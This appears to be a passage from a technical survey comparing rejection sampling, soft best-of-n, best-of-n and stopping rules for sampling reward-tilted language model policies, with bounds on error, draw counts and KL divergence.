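The proposal must cover the target, and the density ratio must have a finite maximum that some outcome attains. Under these assumptions, Caffo and colleagues compare their sampler with an exact one that uses the true maximum and the same draws and random numbers. They prove that for discrete distributions, which include language models, the two sequences of accepted outcomes differ in only finitely many places with probability one. This is because b equals the true maximum once an outcome with the largest ratio has been drawn, and the samplers are identical from then on.

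For continuous distributions the result is a little weaker. The probability that the ith accepted value differs from the exact sampler's falls at least as fast as 1/i. If the quantity being averaged is not too heavy-tailed, this is fast enough for averages over the accepted values to converge to the right answer, with the same normal distribution of errors as averages over exact samples.

These theorems describe long runs. If the top-scoring response to a prompt has a probability of one in a trillion, it takes a trillion draws on average to appear, and the "finitely many" errors can include every response that anyone reads. Caffo and colleagues warn that their method cannot simply replace the standard one when only a single sample is wanted. This is usually the case when answering prompts, since each prompt has its own maximum and the search for it starts again. In the bell-curve example,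 the running-maximum sampler accepts the second draw 63% of the time, so its first output is not much better than a plain draw from the reference model.

Their simulations, on a small statistical model where they could work out the true maximum, show that the rate of wrong acceptances depends heavily on the proposal. With a good proposal, for which the exact sampler accepts over 85% of draws, the average rate was 10% in runs of two and almost zero in runs of 100. With a poor one, for which it accepts 2%, the average rate was 77% in runs of two, 33% in runs of ten and 7% in runs of 100. Language models tilted strongly towards high reward are closer to the second case.

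One precaution is to collect many draws before accepting any. *An Easy Rejection Sampling Baseline via Gradient Refined Proposals* (2023) takes at least 500 per round, uses the maximum over all of them, and reports that the estimate settles in under 100 iterations. This may not hold for rewards with long tails. In the bell-curve example, the largest of 500 rewards is typically about 3σ, which gives an error of roughly 0.08. Raising the typical maximum to 4σ takes about 22,000 draws. Liu and colleagues use only 64 responses per prompt.

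Caffo and colleagues also offer a safety margin. If the log of the density ratio has a single smooth peak, the gap between the two largest values seen can be used to estimate how far away the true maximum might be. Applied to rewards, their formula adds 9.3 times the gap between the two largest rewards to the largest one, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit. With the poor proposal and runs of ten, a margin of this kind reduced wrong acceptances from 33% to 10%. However, the factor of 9.3 relies on a smooth peak in one dimension, and there is no reason to expect a reward model's scores over text to have one.

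They also propose a test for an infinite maximum, which uses the spacing of the highest values to check for a tail heavier than exponential. A bell curve's tail is lighter than exponential, so the test would be unlikely to detect the lack of a finite bound in the example above.

### Estimating the normalizer

Pilot draws can also estimate Z: the average of exp(r/β) over the pilot is an estimate, Ẑ, which allows a different way of setting the bound. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a sampler in which the user chooses M, the density-ratio bound, and the algorithm accepts each new response with probability

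```
min( 1, exp(r(x, y)/β) / (M · Ẑ) )
```

This is the usual test with a reward bound of β·log(M·Ẑ). When M is large enough to avoid clipping and Ẑ is accurate, M is also the mean number of draws in the sampling stage. The user can therefore choose one M for all prompts, and the reward bound adjusts to the level of each prompt's scores. The same pilot can be used to estimate the acceptance rate and, with the formulas of Eikema and colleagues, the total variation distance from the target.

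The guarantee requires 4M·log(4/δ) pilot draws, where δ is the allowed failure probability. For M = 400 and δ = 0.01, that is about 9,600 draws before the first acceptance test, while the sampling itself takes around 400. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the user still needs a rough idea of the true density-ratio bound to choose M. The paper also finds that estimating Z dominates the computation when high accuracy is required, with the number of draws growing as M/ε² for a relative error of ε.

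The reason is that a small fraction of responses can supply most of the average. In the bell-curve example with σ = 2β, half of Z comes from responses above 2σ, which make up 2.3% of draws. An estimate from 100 pilot draws has a standard error of 73% of the true value. If σ = 4β, half of Z comes from responses above 4σ, or one draw in 31,574. Half of all 1,000-draw pilots then contain nothing above 3.2σ, and their estimates average about a fifth of Z. A single draw at 4σ would push the estimate to three times the true value. Ẑ is correct on average over many pilots, but a typical pilot greatly underestimates Z. This makes the reward bound too low, so the sampler clips more than the user intended.

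Some risk of error remains even in easy problems. Shin and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which has probability 3/4 under the target. All n pilot draws are the worse response with probability 1/2ⁿ, and Ẑ is then half the correct value. They prove that no value of M chosen in advance eliminates the error, although in this example the error shrinks quickly as n grows.

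When successes are rare, it does not shrink quickly. In the pass/fail task where one response in a million passes, with β = 0.05, passing responses supply 99.8% of Z, which is about 486. A pilot of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Every reward in the pilot is then 0, so Ẑ is exactly 1 with no spread, and the maximum and every quantile of the rewards are 0. A sampler that takes its bound from these draws accepts the next response, which almost certainly fails. A sampler that uses B = 1 almost always keeps drawing until a response passes. Nothing in the 10,000 draws indicates that a reward of 1 is possible. That is known only from the program's scoring rule, and a learned reward model has no such rule.

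## Approximating the target with a fixed number of draws

Exact rejection sampling has no upper limit on the number of draws for a prompt, even when B is known. A service that has to answer within a few seconds must limit the draws, so its output only approximates the tilted policy. The service can stop the acceptance loop after n draws, or make exactly n draws and choose among them at random.

### Stopping the loop after n draws

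Truncated rejection sampling applies the usual test to at most n draws and uses a fallback rule if none of them passes. For an acceptance rate a, the failure probability is

```
P(all n rejected) = (1 − a)^n ≤ exp(−a·n)
```

To keep the failure probability below δ, log(1/δ)/a draws are enough. With a tight reward bound this equals M·log(1/δ), so once n is several times M, relatively few extra draws make failure much less likely. In the pass/fail example (5% of responses pass, β = 0.5), the mean number of draws is 5.6. A limit of 36 draws brings the failure probability below one in a thousand, and 71 draws bring it below one in a million.

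A single limit for all prompts works less well. Suppose again that half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 50% and the other half 0.1%. With a limit of 64 draws, the sampler practically never fails on the easy prompts but fails on 94% of the hard ones. It would need a limit of 4,603 draws to reduce the failure rate on the hard prompts to 1%. A developer can at least see these failures and count them for each prompt.

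Accepted responses follow π* exactly, so all of the error comes from the fallback. If F is the distribution of what the sampler returns after a failure, then

```
output         = (1 − q)·π* + q·F        where q = (1 − a)^n
TV(output, π*) = q · TV(F, π*)
```

The simplest fallback is to return the last draw even if it fails the test. Since the last draw is returned whether or not it passes, this is the same as testing n − 1 draws and returning a fresh, untested one if they all fail. The error is (1 − a)^(n−1)·TV(π0, π*), and it shifts the output distribution towards the reference model. Another fallback is to return the highest-scoring rejected draw. The table compares the two in the example with responses A, B and C, at β = 1 with a limit of three draws, where the sampler fails 36% of the time.

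| Response | Tilted policy | Return the last draw | Return the best seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| B | 38% | 34% | 46% |
| C | 34% | 22% | 22% |
| Distance from target | 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Neither fallback can return C, because C is always accepted and so never appears among the rejected draws. In the pass/fail example, passing responses are likewise always accepted, so every rejected response is a failing one and the choice of fallback makes no difference.

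Returning the best seen looks better here, but it is riskier when B is too high. Suppose the developer of the pass/fail sampler sets B = 10 instead of 1 and allows 64 draws. The sampler then accepts almost nothing and relies on its fallback every time. Returning the last draw gives a pass rate of 5%. Returning the best seen turns the method into best-of-64, with a pass rate of 96%. The tilted policy's pass rate is 28%, so the first rule undershoots and the second overshoots by much more. (A developer who would welcome a 96% pass rate should choose a lower β, since the tilted policy at β = 0.5 is then the wrong target.)

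### Soft best-of-n

A sampler that has run out of fresh draws could also go back to the ones it has. It picks one of the n at random, applies the acceptance test, and repeats until something passes. This costs no further generation, and the probability that it ends with a given draw is proportional to exp(r/β). The bound B cancels, so there is no need to run the loop at all:

```
draw y₁, …, yₙ independently from π0(·|x)
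compute wᵢ = exp( r(x, yᵢ)/β ) for each of them
return yᵢ with probability wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
```

In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, called soft best-of-n, as a generalization of best-of-n. It requires neither B nor Z, and it always returns a response. It approaches best-of-n as β approaches zero, and a plain draw from the reference model as β grows without limit. Equivalently, one can add independent noise −β·log(−log u) to each reward, with u uniform between 0 and 1, and return the response with the highest total.

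Soft best-of-n tilts the batch exactly, but the batch is only a sample of what the reference model can produce. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues derive the exact output distribution:

```
P_n(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · E[ 1 / W_y ]
```

W_y is the average of exp(r/β) over a batch that contains y and n − 1 other draws. The tilted policy has the same form with 1/Z in place of the expectation. A high-scoring response raises the average of its own batch, which lowers its chance of selection, so soft best-of-n returns the highest-scoring responses too seldom. Writing ρ(y) for the density ratio π*(y)/π0(y), a Taylor expansion gives the size of this effect for large n:

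```
P_n(y) / π*(y) ≈ 1 + ( E_{π*}[ρ] − ρ(y) ) / n
```

Responses with a density ratio above the target's average appear too rarely, and the others too often. The next table shows the error in the pass/fail example at β = 0.5. Here the total variation distance is how far the pass rate falls below 28%.

| Limit n | Truncated sampler, last draw as fallback | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.146 |
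| 8 | 0.058 | 0.095 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 0.000001 | 0.015 |

With the correct B, the truncated sampler's error falls exponentially, while the error of soft best-of-n only halves each time n doubles. The truncated sampler also stops early, averaging 5.4 draws with a limit of 16, whereas soft best-of-16 always makes 16.

That comparison depends on a bound that is tight and not far above the typical reward. For the earlier bell curve cut off at 5, with β = 1, exact sampling needs about 90 draws on average. With a limit of 20 draws and B = 5, the truncated sampler usually falls back, and its distance from the target is 0.31, hardly better than the 0.38 of a plain draw. The distance for soft best-of-20 is about 0.05. Soft best-of-n also doesn't use B, so in the pass/fail task, soft best-of-64 would still have a pass rate of 26.5% if B were mistakenly set to 10.

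### How fast soft best-of-n converges

The main theorem of Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bounds the KL divergence from the target:

```
KL(π*‖P_n) ≤ log( 1 + χ²/n )
χ² = E_{π0}[ρ²] − 1 = E_{π*}[ρ] − 1
```

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the density ratio under the reference model. The theorem assumes only that the draws are independent and the set of possible responses is finite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n for any reference model, so the divergence is below ε whenever β is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.01, the guarantee holds for β down to 0.62 with 100 draws and 0.17 with 10,000.

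The sinh version is a worst case, like exp(range/β) for the exact sampler. In the pass/fail example at β = 0.1, it requires about 550,000 draws to reach a divergence of 0.01. The actual χ² in that example is 19, so the first version requires only about 1,900.

The theorem bounds KL(π*‖P_n), while the loss in the KL-regularized objective is β·KL(P_n‖π*), with the arguments in the other order. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are close, but the theorem does not bound KL(P_n‖π*).

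Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also claim that the rate of 1/n cannot be improved in general, and that the total variation distance is at least a constant divided by √n. This claim is wrong, as their own example of two responses with rewards 0 and 1 shows. When the two are equally likely and β = 1, their formula for the divergence gives about 0.107 for n = 2 and 0.053 for n = 4. Computing it directly from the output distribution gives 0.030 and 0.0066, so doubling n divides the divergence by more than four. In their calculation, they drop a variance term as negligible, but it is as large as the terms they keep and cancels them.

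The exact output distribution in fact implies a better guarantee. By Jensen's inequality, E[1/W_y] is at least 1/E[W_y], which gives

```
P_n(y) ≥ π*(y) · n / (n − 1 + ρ(y))

TV(P_n, π*) ≤ E_{π*}[ρ] / n = (1 + χ²)/n
```

The second line sums the shortfalls. A shortfall occurs only where ρ(y) exceeds 1, and it is at most π*(y)·ρ(y)/n. So whenever χ² is finite, the total variation distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

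A separate theorem covers the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n falls short of the tilted policy's average reward by at most the fraction (D − 1)/(D − 1 + n). Here D = exp(1/β)/Z is the mean number of draws the exact sampler would need with B = 1. The bound is close to the true shortfall in the pass/fail example, at 22% compared with 20% for n = 16 and β = 0.5.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study how far soft best-of-n moves from the reference model. They rescale rewards so that those of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and prove

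```
KL(P_n‖π0) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−1/β)) )
```

Even a response with reward 1 is selected with probability at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−1/β)) when the other n − 1 responses have reward 0. The resulting bound on the divergence levels off at 1/β as n grows, whereas the divergence of best-of-n can keep growing with log n. The bound is loose. At β = 0.5 it approaches 2, but with evenly spread rewards the tilted policy itself has a divergence of only 0.15.

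Aminian and colleagues also compare soft best-of-n with a policy that always returns a top-scoring response. If the reward model makes no errors, the gap in average reward is at most

```
√( 2·log(1 + (C − 1)/n) ) + β·log C
```

where C is one over the probability that the reference model produces a top-scoring response. More draws shrink the first term but not the second, which is the price of a positive temperature. For long free-form answers C may be astronomically large, and the bound then tells us nothing. It is more useful for tasks such as programming problems with tests, where many responses share the top score.

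### The limit for any selection rule

Could a cleverer rule get much closer to the target with the same n draws? Since no rule can return y with probability above n·π0(y), every rule falls short wherever π*(y) is larger than that. Adding up the shortfalls gives

```
TV(output, π*) ≥ Σ_y max( π*(y) − n·π0(y), 0 )
```

The right-hand side is the target's probability in excess of n times the reference policy's probability, summed over responses. Information theorists call it the E_n-divergence (or E_M, for a threshold M). The same excess limits the error from clipping. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that it never exceeds coverage, a simpler quantity defined as the target's probability of a response with a density ratio of at least M.

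For the bell curve with σ = 2β, no rule can get closer to the target than 0.085 with 55 draws, or closer than 0.010 with 403 draws.

Computing these limits requires the whole distribution of density ratios. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask what one can guarantee from a single summary number, an f-divergence between target and proposal:

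```
D_f(π*‖π0) = E_{π0}[ f(ρ) ]
```

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = f′(1) = 0, so D_f is zero when the distributions are equal. Choosing f(ρ) = ρ·log ρ − ρ + 1 gives the KL divergence, and f(ρ) = (ρ − 1)² gives χ². The faster f grows, the more heavily the divergence penalizes large density ratios. Their theorem states that some selection rule comes within total variation distance ε of the target if n is at least 2 and

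```
n ≥ 2/(1 − ε) · log(2/ε) · (f′)⁻¹( 4·D_f/ε )
```

The last factor is the density ratio at which the slope of f reaches 4·D_f/ε. For KL the slope is log ρ, so the factor is exp(4·KL/ε). For χ² the slope is 2(ρ − 1), so the factor is 1 + 2χ²/ε.

The proof uses rejection sampling with a threshold M on the density ratio. It removes every response with a ratio above M from the target and bounds the probability lost. The sampler then needs roughly M·log(1/ε) draws to produce a sample from the remaining distribution. For a tilted policy, the removed responses are the highest-scoring ones. Clipping works better in practice because it keeps these responses and only reduces their frequency. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies this analysis to language models and uses approximate rejection sampling as part of a χ²-regularized method.

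Block and Polyanskiy also prove a lower bound. For any ε up to 1/4 and any divergence D above a small minimum, there is a pair of distributions with D_f at most D for which every selection rule needs at least ½·(f′)⁻¹(D/(2ε)) draws. The table shows both results for a divergence of 1.

| What is known | Allowed error ε | Draws that always suffice | Draws that some pair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
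| KL = 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 75 |
| KL = 1 | 0.01 | about 10¹⁷⁵ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| χ² = 1 | 0.1 | 140 | 2 |
| χ² = 1 | 0.01 | 2,152 | 13 |

The two columns are far apart, so the theorem is of little use for choosing n, but it does establish how fast the worst-case error falls. Given only a bound on the KL divergence, the error falls roughly as KL/log n, so halving it can require squaring the number of draws. With a bound on χ², it falls roughly as χ²/n, and doubling the number of draws is enough to roughly halve it.

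The construction behind the lower bound shows why KL gives such a weak guarantee. Suppose the target assigns 2% probability to some set of responses, while the reference model assigns it probability 0.01/n. The chance that n draws include a response from this set is at most 1%, so every selection rule returns one with probability at least 0.01 below the target's. For n = 1,000, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.13 and χ² is about 40. For n = 1,000,000, KL is only 0.27, but χ² is about 40,000. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it increases only slightly when these responses become a thousand times rarer under the reference model.

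In this construction the two distributions change with n, but for commonly used divergences, including KL and χ², Block and Polyanskiy find a single fixed pair for which the error falls at almost the slow rate for all sufficiently large n. If the slope of f is bounded, as it is for total variation distance, the error may never go to zero, because π* can be within 0.1 of π0 and still give some probability to responses the reference model never produces.

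Soft best-of-n has an error of at most (1 + χ²)/n, which is the best possible dependence on n given only a bound on χ². For χ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, it needs at most 200 draws, compared with 2,152 under the general theorem. Other samplers may do better when the reward distribution is easier than the worst case, as the truncated sampler does in the pass/fail example.

### Choosing a bound to fit the budget

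The truncated sampler did badly on the bell curve because its bound of 5 was correct but too high for 20 draws. Lowering the bound introduces clipping error but makes fallbacks rarer. With a bound of 2.3, the acceptance rate rises from 1.1% to 16%, and the total error for 20 draws falls from 0.31 to 0.03. This error is somewhat lower than that of soft best-of-20 but still well above the theoretical minimum of 0.0016.

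Eikema and colleagues call their clipped sampler quasi-rejection sampling. It accepts a response with probability min(1, w/c), where w is the response's unnormalized target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and c is a cutoff the user chooses. When the draws come from the reference model, w is exp(r/β), and c corresponds to a reward bound of β·log c. *disco* (2023), a paper on a software toolkit for controlling language models, recommends using the method as a second stage, after training has moved the proposal close to the target.

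Eikema and colleagues prove that raising c never increases any f-divergence from the target, although it lowers the acceptance rate. Both can be estimated for many values of c from a single batch of proposal draws:

```
acceptance rate ≈ average of min(1, w/c)

TV ≈ ½ · average of | w/Ẑ − min(w, c)/Ẑ_c |
```

Ẑ is the batch average of w, and Ẑ_c is the batch average of min(w, c). A developer can plot one estimate against the other and choose a cutoff before generating any output. Quasi-rejection sampling has no fixed limit on the number of draws, so a strict budget requires a fallback. With the fallback, the total error is at most the clipping error plus the failure probability, and the developer can estimate both from the same batch.

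Like any pilot, this batch can miss rare high-scoring responses, and it takes a lot of computation when each prompt gets only one response. Soft best-of-n doesn't need a pilot batch, so it is more practical in that case if the largest reward is unknown.

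## What best-of-n buys for the same number of draws

Best-of-n usually approximates the tilted policy poorly, but a developer may care more about getting high-scoring responses from few draws than about matching that policy. Best-of-n does well against exact sampling when the two are compared on average reward, distance from the reference model, and number of draws. With pass/fail rewards, it is as good as exact sampling on these measures.

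### The n-fold cap

No rule for choosing among n draws can return a given response more than n times as often as the reference model does, so best-of-n can't reproduce a tilted policy whose density-ratio bound M is larger than n.

For long answers, where each response is very rare, best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability of response y by almost exactly n·F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this form to treat best-of-n and the tilted policy as two ways of reweighting the reference model. The table compares the weights for the earlier bell curve with no upper limit, mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 2β. With n = 27, both policies have the same average reward, 2σ.

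| Reward of the response | Weight in the tilted policy | Weight in best-of-27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.0000004 |
| σ | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2σ | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 3σ | 55 | 26.1 |
| 4σ | 403 | 27.0 |
| 5σ | 2,981 | 27.0 |

The tilted policy's weights keep growing by the same factor at each step, while best-of-27's weights level off at 27. Best-of-27 compensates in the middle of the range and almost never returns a response of average quality.

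### On a fixed pool, nothing scores higher

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n drawn responses, so no other way of choosing from the same pool can score higher. Sriraman and Block use this fact to show that best-of-n scores at least as well as approximate rejection sampling with the same n draws. It also applies to soft best-of-n and to truncated rejection sampling with any fallback. These alternatives give up some reward to stay closer to the target.

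The argument concerns only the reward model's own score, which may be wrong. It also assumes a pool of fixed size. A method that draws more responses when the first ones are poor, and fewer when they are good, can beat best-of-n with the same average number of draws.

### Pass/fail rewards

In the pass/fail example, 5% of the reference model's responses pass, and at β = 0.5 the tilted policy's pass rate is 28%. Exact sampling reaches that rate with 5.6 draws on average. Best-of-n has a pass rate of 1 − 0.95^n, which equals 28% at n = 6.4, so exact sampling appears to need about an eighth fewer draws.

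The difference arises only because best-of-n keeps drawing after it has found a passing response, which cannot improve the result. Suppose instead that it stops at the first pass. For a pass rate p, it makes a kth draw only if the first k − 1 all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these up for k from 1 to n gives the expected number of draws:

```
E[N] = 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^(n−1)
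     = ( 1 − (1−p)^n ) / p
```

The numerator is the output's pass rate, so E[N] is that rate divided by p. The exact sampler accepts every passing response it draws, so its output's pass rate is p/a, where a is the acceptance rate. Its expected number of draws is 1/a, which is also its output's pass rate divided by p. With p = 0.05, both methods need 0.28/0.05 = 5.6 draws on average for an output pass rate of 28%.

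When the pass rates match, the two outputs also have the same distribution, and therefore the same average reward and KL divergence. All passing responses have the same reward, so both methods return them in the reference model's proportions, and the same is true of failing responses. So with pass/fail rewards, best-of-n samples exactly from a tilted policy. Best-of-6 corresponds to β = 0.52 and best-of-7 to β = 0.475. To get β = 0.5, one can set the limit to 7 draws 41% of the time and to 6 otherwise.

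This version never uses more than 7 draws, while the exact sampler needs more than 7 a quarter of the time. However, the right n depends on the prompt's pass rate. On an easier prompt where half the responses pass, best-of-6 passes 98% of the time, but the tilted policy at β = 0.5 passes only 88% of the time. A developer who wants the same β on every prompt would have to know each prompt's pass rate to choose n, whereas the exact sampler needs only the bound B = 1.

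### Bell-curve rewards

The methods perform differently when the reward has many levels. The next table compares them on the same bell curve. No exact sampler exists for this target, so the comparison uses clipped rejection sampling with two reward bounds. The win rate is the chance that a response scores higher than a single draw from the reference model.

| Method | Average draws | Average reward | KL from reference | Win rate |
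|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 1.84σ | 2.00 | 95.0% |
| Rejection, bound at 3σ | 60 | 1.84σ | 1.72 | 91.4% |
| Best-of-27 | 27 | 2.00σ | 2.33 | 96.4% |
| Rejection, bound at 4σ | 407 | 1.97σ | 1.95 | 92.1% |
| Tilted policy | no finite number | 2.00σ | 2.00 | 92.1% |

Best-of-27 matches the tilted policy's average reward, but its divergence is 2.33 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms) rather than 2.00. Best-of-19 matches the tilted policy's divergence but has an average reward 0.16σ lower. Compared with best-of-27, closely approximating the tilted policy lowers the divergence by a third of a nat and takes about 380 more draws.

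For the same number of draws, best-of-n gets a much higher average reward. To use only 27 draws on average, clipped rejection sampling has to lower its bound to about 2.56σ, which reduces its average reward to 1.71σ. If best-of-n instead uses 407 draws, it averages about 2.97σ, although its KL divergence is 5.0.

The KL-regularized objective subtracts β, which is half of σ, for each nat of KL divergence, so reducing the divergence by a third of a nat raises the objective as much as about 0.17σ of extra reward. That is a real improvement for someone who takes the objective literally, but a small one for fifteen times as many draws.

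Best-of-27 outputs have the right average score but only about half the spread of the target. Under the tilted policy, 16% of responses score below σ and another 16% above 3σ, compared with 0.9% and 3.6% for best-of-27. Supplying the missing low-scoring responses would take very few extra draws, since most draws from π0 score below σ. Exact sampling needs its extra draws mostly for the high-scoring responses. By the argument that gave the minimum number of draws for exact sampling, any procedure that returns a response from some set with probability s needs at least s/π0(set) draws on average. Putting 16% of responses above 3σ therefore takes at least 118 draws on average, and matching the target's 2.3% above 4σ takes at least 718.

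So rejection sampling uses its hundreds of additional draws to reproduce the far upper tail. Best-of-27 has the same average without that tail because it more often returns responses between about 1.3σ and 2.6σ.

Best-of-n has the higher win rates in the last column of the table. At a divergence of 2.00, best-of-19 beats the reference model in 95% of comparisons, and the tilted policy does so in 92%. The tilted policy has a higher average score because of a few very high scores, but a win rate counts those the same as narrow wins.

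Gui and colleagues show that this holds generally. They derive the policy with the highest win rate for each level of KL divergence, again assuming that any single response is very rare. It is also a tilted policy, but it replaces each reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), which is almost as high. By their formulas, the highest possible win rate at the KL divergence of best-of-2 is 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2, and by n = 27 the difference is less than 0.01 percentage points. A developer who only wants to win comparisons while staying near the reference model therefore has little reason to use a more elaborate method.

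### Accepting the first response above a threshold

A third method keeps the loop of rejection sampling but replaces its random threshold with a fixed one. It draws responses until one scores at least some chosen value and returns that response. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and analyse it with w as the probability that a single draw reaches the threshold:

```
E[N] = 1/w        KL = log(1/w)        win rate = 1 − w/2
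```

They also found that if the method took N draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Averaging this sum over many runs therefore estimates the divergence without access to the model's probabilities.

On the bell curve, a threshold of 1.57σ gives an average reward of 2σ with 17 draws on average, compared with 27 for best-of-n. A higher threshold that uses 27 draws on average raises the average reward to 2.19σ. Both thresholds have a larger divergence than best-of-27, at 2.85 and 3.30 nats compared with 2.33. It follows from the formulas that, for the same average number of draws, the threshold rule loses to the reference model about half as often as best-of-n does, but its divergence is nearly one nat larger.

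No procedure gets a higher average reward than the threshold rule from the same average number of draws. A procedure that makes m draws on average can return any given response at most m times as often as the reference model does. The threshold rule reaches this limit for the top 1/m of responses by reward and never returns the others, which maximizes the average reward.

Among best-of-n, the threshold rule, and near-exact sampling, the methods that use more compute have lower divergence. Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to trade off compute, reward and divergence, and suggest combining the threshold rule with best-of-n.

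The threshold rule requires a developer to know the reward that marks the top 1/m of responses to each prompt. Sriraman and Block avoid this by drawing N responses and returning one at random from the N/m that score highest. With N = 100 and m = 20, the method picks one of the top five. Its win rate, measured by the reward model, is within 1/N of the threshold rule's. Sriraman and Block also state that the total variation distance between the two is at most 1/N, but this can't be right. When N = m, the method is best-of-N, and for large N it returns a response below the threshold about 37% of the time, which the threshold rule never does.

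### Learning when to stop

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, set the threshold by weighing reward against the cost of drawing. They treat each response as a box in the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Opening a box costs c and reveals a random reward. The player may stop at any time and keep the best reward found. When all boxes have the same known distribution, the optimal strategy is to stop once a reward reaches the "fair cap" τ, defined by

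```
E[ max(r − τ, 0) ] = c
```

At this level, the expected gain from one more draw equals the amount deducted for making it. For normally distributed rewards and a deduction of 0.0148σ per draw, the fair cap is 1.79σ and the rule results in 27 draws on average. Its average reward after deductions is 1.79σ, compared with 1.60σ for the best fixed n, which is 28 or 29.

For a language model the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate it while drawing:

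1. Draw a minimum number of responses.
2. Exponentiate the rewards and fit an exponential distribution to those above the median.
3. From the fit, estimate κ, the 99th percentile of the rewards, and convert each reward v into an "acceptance rate" of min(1, 2·exp(v)/(exp(v) + exp(κ))), which puts all prompts on the same scale.
4. Compute a deliberately high estimate of the fair cap and stop if the best response so far reaches it. Otherwise draw again and repeat from the second step.

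The high estimate in the last step makes the method less likely to stop before it has learned what the prompt's good responses look like. Kalayci and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version in which rewards follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most about the mean reward of one draw, up to logarithmic factors. They also note that no stopping rule can offer such a guarantee for every distribution. The task where one response in a million passes illustrates the difficulty.

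The experiments used 200 prompts, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. Each combination had 960 responses, replayed in 100 random orders. For most cost settings, the adaptive method found a higher-scoring response than best-of-n with the same average number of draws in more than 54% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A variant that aims for a given acceptance rate needed 15–35% fewer draws than best-of-n for targets of 0.75 and above. On the bell curve, where the threshold is known, the saving is 36%.

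These results are conservative in one respect, because the comparison gave best-of-n a separate n for each prompt, matched to the adaptive method's behavior on that prompt. A real service would use one n for all prompts and waste more draws on the easy ones. But the savings figure is also biased upward, because the acceptance rate does not increase for scores above the estimated 99th percentile. Best-of-n often exceeds that level when n is large, and stopping early then does not lower the measured acceptance rate.

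*BEACON* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It starts with a prior over the mean and variance of a prompt's rewards, updates it after each draw, and stops when the expected gain from continuing is no longer worth the extra compute. It also caps the number of draws, so the maximum compute is known in advance.

### Waiting time and parallel draws

Average draw counts don't measure how long a user has to wait. Best-of-n can generate all its responses at once, in which case the user waits for the slowest one. Rejection sampling and threshold rules need some results to determine whether to continue.

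Methods that stop early can draw in batches, but they then save fewer draws. In the pass/fail example, exact sampling in batches of eight takes 1.26 rounds on average and generates 10.1 responses. Best-of-n can't stop early when run in a single round, but it needs only 6 or 7 responses to produce the same distribution. On a service with spare parallel capacity, best-of-n is therefore faster and generates fewer responses in this example. A system that generates one response at a time should stop at the first response that passes.

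Best-of-n also makes computation easier to plan. A thousand prompts at n = 16 require 16,000 responses, whereas the total for rejection sampling depends heavily on the hardest prompts.

### Whole numbers and reward scale

Best-of-n offers only a limited choice of strengths because n is a whole number. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 raises the average reward on the bell curve from 0 to 0.56σ, whereas β can take any value. Choosing n at random allows strengths in between. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Best-of-Poisson, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, whose mean μ can vary continuously. They found that when rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the method's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average reward by at most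 0.007.

Exact rejection sampling takes about as many draws as Best-of-Poisson in the setting studied by Khalaf and colleagues, who present Best-of-Poisson as a practical substitute for a tilted policy they consider impossible to sample from. At β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs 10.0 draws on average, and Best-of-Poisson needs 9.9 to reach the same average reward. Best-of-Poisson does have two advantages. It can fix n before it starts, so its draws can run in parallel, and it needs only the order of the rewards. When the rewards are not evenly spread, however, it approximates a policy tilted by rank, which on the bell curve is not the tilted policy that RLHF aims at.

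Because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, it does not adjust when the differences between them are small. Suppose that the responses to a second prompt are all about equally good, so that σ is only 0.2β. The tilted policy is then only 0.02 nats from the reference model, and rejection sampling with a bound at 4σ needs 2.2 draws on average. Best-of-27 still makes 27 draws and moves 2.33 nats away, exactly as it did on the first prompt. It gains 0.4β of reward but incurs a KL penalty of 2.33β, so it does worse on the KL-regularized objective than a single draw from the reference model. Soft best-of-n takes the size of the differences into account while keeping the number of draws fixed.

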